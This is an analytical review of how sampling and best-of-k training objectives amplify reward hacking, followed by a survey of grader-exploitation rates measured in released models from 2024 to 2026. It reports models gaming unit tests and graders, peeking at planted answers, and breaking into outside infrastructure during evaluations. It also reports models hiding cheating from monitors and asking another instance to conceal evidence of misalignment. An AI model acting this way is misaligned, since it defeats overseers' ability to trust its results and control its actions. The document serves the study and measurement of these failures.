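Selection can also harm a policy that training has already made reliable. In *RLDX-1 Technical Report*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to twist a light bulb in its socket until it lit. After learning from human demonstrations, the robot needed 12.7 twists on average. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 8.5 after one round and 4.1 after three.

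At each decision, the researchers then sampled eight short sequences of movements and chose the one with the highest long-term value, as estimated by a learned critic. This selection reduced the first-round policy's average from 8.5 twists to 4.9, but increased the second-round policy's average by 2.3 twists and the third-round policy's by 2.2. Sampling 32 candidates instead of eight didn't help the first-round policy any further.

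Kim and colleagues conclude that sampling helps mainly through exploration. Early in training, it can find good movements that the critic rates highly but the policy still misses, whereas any added randomness makes a nearly converged policy perform worse.

The decline could also have come from the sampling temperature or the critic. The researchers raised the temperature to make the candidates differ, which made unusual movements more likely. This alone could have harmed the later policies, whose normal movements were already good. The critic relied on internal features from the first-round policy, so it may have been less accurate for the later ones. Running the later policies at the higher temperature without selection would separate these two effects.

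Raising the sampling temperature can restore the variety that training removed, but the additional candidates may be worse. In an offline test, the critic clearly separated the best candidate from the average only at temperatures that were unsafe on the real robot.

### Training for the best of many answers

Nakano and colleagues suggested adapting reinforcement learning to the selection that follows it. Ordinary training maximises the expected score of one answer. Bagirov and colleagues instead maximise *max@k*, the expected best score among k answers:

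max@k = E[max(r(y_1), …, r(y_k))]

With a pass/fail grader, this objective is the same as pass@k, except that false positives count as passes. If one answer passes with probability p, a small rise in p increases the chance that at least one of k answers passes by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that rise. For k = 8, the multiplier is 6.9 at a pass rate of 2% and only 0.06 at 50%, whereas in ordinary training it is always 1. The new objective therefore gives much more weight to improvement on problems the policy rarely solves than on those it often solves.

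To estimate how the policy should change, the method draws n answers and considers every set of k among them. Each answer's credit is the sum of the best scores in all sets that contain it, divided by the total number of sets. Suppose there are four answers and k is 2, which gives six pairs:

- If one answer passes, it gets a credit of 3/6 and each failing answer gets 1/6.
- If two pass, they get 3/6 each and the failing answers get 2/6.
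- If three pass, all four get 3/6, because every pair already contains a pass, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

A failing answer gets some credit because it shares a pair with a passing one. The update then subtracts the group's average credit, so failing answers still become less likely when only one or two answers in the group pass. Bagirov and colleagues also derived a correction for training on answers sampled from a slightly older version of the policy.

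The table compares their method with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each score is the average share of tests passed by one program or by the best of 128.

| Training | Contest problems: one, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench: one, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7%, 71.0% | 26.6%, 59.8% |
| Ordinary | 39.7%, 68.8% | 33.9%, 58.6% |
| For max@k | 37.0%, 71.8% | 33.8%, 61.6% |

On the contest problems, training with the new objective avoided the loss at 128 samples but reduced single-answer performance somewhat. On LiveCodeBench, it avoided the loss with almost no drop in single-answer performance. However, its best-of-128 result was only slightly better than the untrained model's, and part of its advantage came from making three updates per batch of answers. Ordinary training with the same number of updates reached 60.8% on LiveCodeBench with 128 samples.

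Estimating the best of k answers this way requires at least k answers per prompt during training, which becomes expensive if the deployed system will draw hundreds. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, avoid this by extrapolating from a smaller group. They assume that the upper end of the score distribution follows a normal curve. The expected best of N answers is then approximately

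V_N ≈ μ_tail + c · σ_tail

where μ_tail and σ_tail are the mean and standard deviation of the highest-scoring answers, such as the top quarter, and c is a constant that grows slowly with N. For the top quarter and N = 128, c is about 2.7. If the top 16 of 64 answers have a mean score of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected best of 128 is about 3.35. Training then uses *tail-extrapolated advantages*, which favour answers that would raise this estimate.

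Li and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a reward model scoring its answers to general instructions. With 64 answers drawn per prompt in training, the best of 128 answers scored 13.72 on average, compared with 12.15 for GRPO without division by the standard deviation and 13.12 for GRPO with it. The method also beat both on single answers. When the researchers extrapolated further, raising the target N from 128 to 512, most of the improvement over GRPO without the division disappeared, even when they evaluated the best of 512 answers.

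### When the highest scores are exploits

A tail-seeking objective strongly rewards a policy for keeping rare exploits. Suppose that 2% of answers exploit the grader and earn a bonus that no honest answer can match. Under ordinary training, these exploits add 2% of the bonus to the average reward. With 128 samples, 92.5% of sets contain at least one exploit, so under max@128 they add 92.5% of the bonus, about 46 times as much. Making every answer an exploit would add only the remaining 7.5%. The objective can therefore favour a policy that rarely produces an exploit in a single answer but nearly always returns one after selection.

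Tail extrapolation also gives disproportionate credit to extreme scores. In the example with a tail mean of 2.0, the top quarter begins at a score of about 1.4. Before the method subtracts the group's average credit, an answer that scores 3 gets a credit of 3.3 and one that scores 4 gets 12.4. If the higher score comes from an error in the reward model, training reinforces the wrongly scored answer almost four times as strongly as the accurately scored one.

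With a pass/fail grader, the max@k objective puts most weight on problems with few passing answers, where false positives often outnumber correct answers. The objective doesn't distinguish false positives from correct answers, so it may help the policy discover rare exploits on some problems as well as rare solutions on others.

Li and colleagues provide a partial test with graded scores. They had another language model, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, compare the selected answers from policies trained with and without tail extrapolation, and it preferred those from the tail-trained policy in 54% to 64% of pairs. If the method had mainly taught the policy to exploit the reward model, this preference should have weakened as the number of samples grew. For the model trained with 64 answers per prompt, the preference was 61% with 128 samples, 56% with 256 and 58% with 512. For the model trained with 32, it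 rose from 56% to 64%. The tail-trained policy's answers were also slightly shorter than GRPO's, so the method wasn't exploiting a preference for length.

This is mildly reassuring, but each percentage comes from 250 pairs and has a margin of error of about six points. The judging model may share some of the reward model's errors. Both policies also drew the same number of samples in each comparison, so the quality of both could have declined together without changing the percentages. A more direct test would train both kinds of policy against a grader with a known flaw, then count exploits of that flaw in single answers and in selected answers.

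## Grader exploitation observed in released models, 2024 to 2026

Developers and outside testers have repeatedly caught released models exploiting graders. Nearly all of their tests record single attempts, so they indicate how often a trained model produces an exploit, but not how much more often a system that uses sampling or search would return one.

### Early cases

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the logs of its agent tests and found two kinds of cheating. Agents either got hold of the answer instead of working it out (*solution contamination*) or exploited a weakness in the scoring (*grader gaming*).

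Both kinds of exploitation date back to the first reasoning models. In 2024, OpenAI gave o1-preview a security challenge whose target machine had failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network for the target, found a misconfigured management service and used it to get the answer. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed unit tests by returning the expected values, usually after several attempts at a real solution had failed. Anthropic traced this behavior to reinforcement learning.

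OpenAI's o3 often exploited graders on some tasks, even when asked not to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces rates that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured in 2025. With the original prompt, o3 exploited the grader in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when the prompt also asked the model not to cheat, and 95% when it asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. None of the wordings tested brought the rate below 70%.

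*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses unit tests that contradict the task description. According to Rogero, more capable models generally exploited these tests more often, but Claude models were an exception.

An early case involved a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. The system generated many kernels, tested them for correctness and speed, and developed the best ones further. Outside users then failed to reproduce some of the reported speed-ups. Sakana found that the search had produced some kernels that exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check.

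A kernel that skips part of its calculation can be extremely fast, so a search for the fastest kernel will favour it once the correctness check no longer works. This is an example of the winner's curse. But without knowing how often a single attempt contained the exploit, we can't tell how much the search increased that rate.

### Tests of the 2026 models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored five models during tests of their offensive cyber skills, in which a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment. According to The Decoder, which gives results for 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the runs were independent, each figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of the middle three models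 could be due to chance.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend in cheating with capability, but five models from two developers are too few to rule one out. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. The figures count attempts to cheat, and to AISI's knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

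METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same set-up. For example, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure. Counting it as success inflated the estimate more than 20-fold, to over 270 hours, although METR did not consider any of its estimates for Sol robust.

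*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, found much higher rates of cheating. It gave agents hard assignments that implied a duty to work honestly, and planted clues leading to a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to identify where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file of coordinates. The benchmark counts it as cheating if the agent tries to read or use the file, but not if it only notices the clue. The overall score averages ten categories, from mathematics to board games.

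Infobae reported that the first results, in September 2026, ranged from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. Later results were 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

In December, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Gray Swan's announcement (2026) gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for a group of OpenAI and Anthropic models that includes GPT-6 Astra. Four models appear in both the tracker and CheatBench.

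| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | between 0.7% and 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

In both CheatBench and Gray Swan's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 exploited graders far more than Claude Opus 5.5 did. The Grok result is consistent with the findings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who saw the highest rates in the older Grok 4. For GPT-6 Astra, however, CheatBench's figure is at least five times Gray Swan's.

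Exploitation has also gone beyond the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Rogero, the agents were apparently trying to cheat on the tests that OpenAI had assigned. Phan and colleagues note that OpenAI named reward gaming as a contributing factor. The incident shows how serious an exploit can be, but not how often exploits occur.

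### Why the rates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as cheating. AISI counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules. METR counts exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies the task disallows. Phan and colleagues count a wider range of behaviour. In their mathematics tasks, an agent cheats by opening a planted proof, even if it discards the proof or reports what it did. In some tasks that forbid code, an agent cheats by writing a program that finds the right answer. One category measures *sycophancy*, the tendency to shift an estimate towards the user's own view.

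Many of these actions are not grader exploitation in the strict sense, because the agent may gain no score from them or may earn its score with a correct answer. CheatBench's overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a grader would accept a wrong answer.

The rates also depend on whether the prompt rules out the shortcut. CheatBench's standard prompts mostly rely on common sense instead of explicitly forbidding it. Phan and colleagues repeated the tests with one of two short reminders added to the prompt. The table gives the average scores.

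| Model | Standard prompt | "submit your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

A reminder of a few words removes over 90% of Astra's measured cheating. That drop is large enough to explain the difference between its two rates in the earlier table if Gray Swan's scenarios rule out shortcuts more clearly. The first reminder has little effect on Gemini. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the CheatBench team says that developers have made models very strongly inclined to follow instructions. That would fit Astra cheating far less when reminded, while o3 kept exploiting its grader when asked not to, although the two models faced different tasks.

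Prompt wording unrelated to honesty can matter as much. In a chess test by another researcher, the prompt asked agents to show that they could beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do by playing on its own. Astra used a chess engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the prompt asked about chess ability with other players, the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but Astra's drop is far too large to be due to chance.

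Reminders not to take shortcuts work less well when a shortcut looks like ordinary work. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the data of machine-learning tasks. Each was a pattern that improved a model's predictions on the public test data but not on held-out data, and using it broke no stated rule. Agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs, and telling them not to take it made little difference. The agents may not have recognised the pattern as a shortcut, in which case part of this rate reflects poor judgement about data rather than a willingness to exploit the grader.

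Planted bait raises rates because it puts a shortcut within reach of every run. The chance that an agent takes the bait is

P(takes it) = P(finds it) × P(takes it, given that it has found it)

How often an agent takes the bait depends on how often it finds it and how willing it is to use it. An agent that finds the bait in 40% of runs and takes it half of those times takes it in 20% of all runs. A more thorough agent that finds it in 90% of runs would take it in 45%, even if it were no more willing to cheat. On four tasks, Phan and colleagues found that the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered the bait less often than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and were also less likely to take it once they had. The newer models therefore take the bait more often partly because they search better and partly because they are more willing to use what they find.

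Difficulty probably explains much of CheatBench's high range. In several of its tasks, honest work can't pass, although the agent can't know this at the start. The checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted number, and the checker for protein designs accepts only planted sequences. In one run of the protein task, after the checker rejected seven of its designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action.

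These rates mostly describe what agents do after honest attempts have failed. Thaman also found more exploitation in that situation. In AISI's most extreme case, a misconfigured task was impossible to solve, which led the model to run code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. Rates should be much lower on tasks well within a model's ability.

The software around the model, called the *harness*, can matter as much as the prompt. Phan and colleagues ran six models both in their developers' own harnesses and in a general one. Muse Spark's average rate rose from 41.6% in its developer's harness to 96.6% in the general one. Astra's average barely changed, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games. A published rate therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a developer who uses the same model in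 another product may see quite different behaviour.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting exploits on programming problems: language model judges, held-out unit tests and a detector of edited test files. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. AISI adjusted its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

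Even a good judge is unreliable when exploits are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. If the true exploit rate is 50%, the measured rate is 46%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the flagged runs are honest. Differences between the best models, such as one at 0.8% and another at 4.1%, are therefore much less certain than the difference between either and a model at 62.8%.

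### Evidence that training can reduce exploitation

The most direct comparison is between two of Anthropic's Opus models, both run in Anthropic's own harness. Claude Opus 5 cheated at an average rate of 48.8% across CheatBench's nine categories of agent tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 at about 11%. In creative writing, the rate fell from 100% to zero. Opus 5.5 is a newer version of a strong model, so it is unlikely to have scored lower by failing to find the bait, as a weak model can. A change in training is the most plausible cause, although Phan and colleagues' results don't show which change, and updates to the harness may have contributed.

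The weak link between capability and exploitation also suggests that developers' choices matter. Rogero reviews several conflicting results. In a report from the software company Cursor, more capable models generally exploited graders more, except among GPT models, but on *SpecBench*, a test of long coding tasks, more capable models exploited them less. OpenAI and Anthropic models take the top seven places in Gray Swan's tracker, whereas low rates would be rare among the strongest models if reinforcement learning inevitably made stronger models exploit graders more.

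Claude Opus 5.5 had a low overall exploitation score, but it opened planted proofs in 62% of its mathematics runs. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities they had planned. Training may teach a model to avoid familiar kinds of exploit without making it less likely to find new ones.

METR raises the possibility that later models may exploit graders less visibly because they have learned to avoid detection. It finds Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI detected and reported it, and says that a sharp fall in such behaviour could increase its concern. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought.

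Models might also cheat less when they suspect a test. In CheatBench, agents that voiced such a suspicion cheated in 74.6% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the others. This is weaker evidence against that possibility than it seems, because an agent often has to find the planted opportunity to cheat before it suspects a test. Agents that never find the opportunity can't use it, which lowers the cheating rate in the other group. A fair comparison would include only runs in which the agent found the opportunity.

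The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is still good evidence that a developer can reduce attempts of known kinds, because CheatBench scores the model's actions rather than its own account of them. It is much weaker evidence that the tendency to exploit graders is gone. Reinforcement learning also keeps producing new exploits. Phan and colleagues cite a training run that Anthropic rolled back after agents had learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned, and to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

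### From single attempts to sampling and search

A model's single-attempt exploit rate doesn't determine how often exploits appear in repeated attempts, because that also depends on how the exploits are spread across tasks. Suppose a model exploits the grader in 0.8% of attempts, averaged over 25 tasks. If every task has the same rate, a set of 16 attempts at a task has a 12% chance of containing at least one exploit. If all the exploits occur on one task, where the rate is 20%, the chance is 97% for that task and zero for the others, which averages to 3.9%.

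In CheatBench's software category, Phan and colleagues count a task as positive if any recorded attempt cheats, so the rate depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of cheating, four independent attempts would give a rate of 19%. These figures therefore aren't directly comparable with rates per run.

A system can return an exploit only if it also passes the grader, and many of the recorded attempts would not. Even if every exploit passed, a rate of 0.8%, the lowest in Gray Swan's tracker, would matter little on a task that the model usually solves. But on a task that it solves only 0.4% of the time, two thirds of passing answers would be exploits, and a system that draws 100 answers and returns one that passes would return an exploit in 47% of runs. Even the lowest rate would therefore not guarantee safety under heavy sampling on very hard problems.

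Higher reasoning effort may also raise the rate of grader exploitation within one run, since a more thorough agent finds more chances to exploit the grader. Using a stronger model to choose among proposed actions did not visibly increase exploits in the check of terminal agents.
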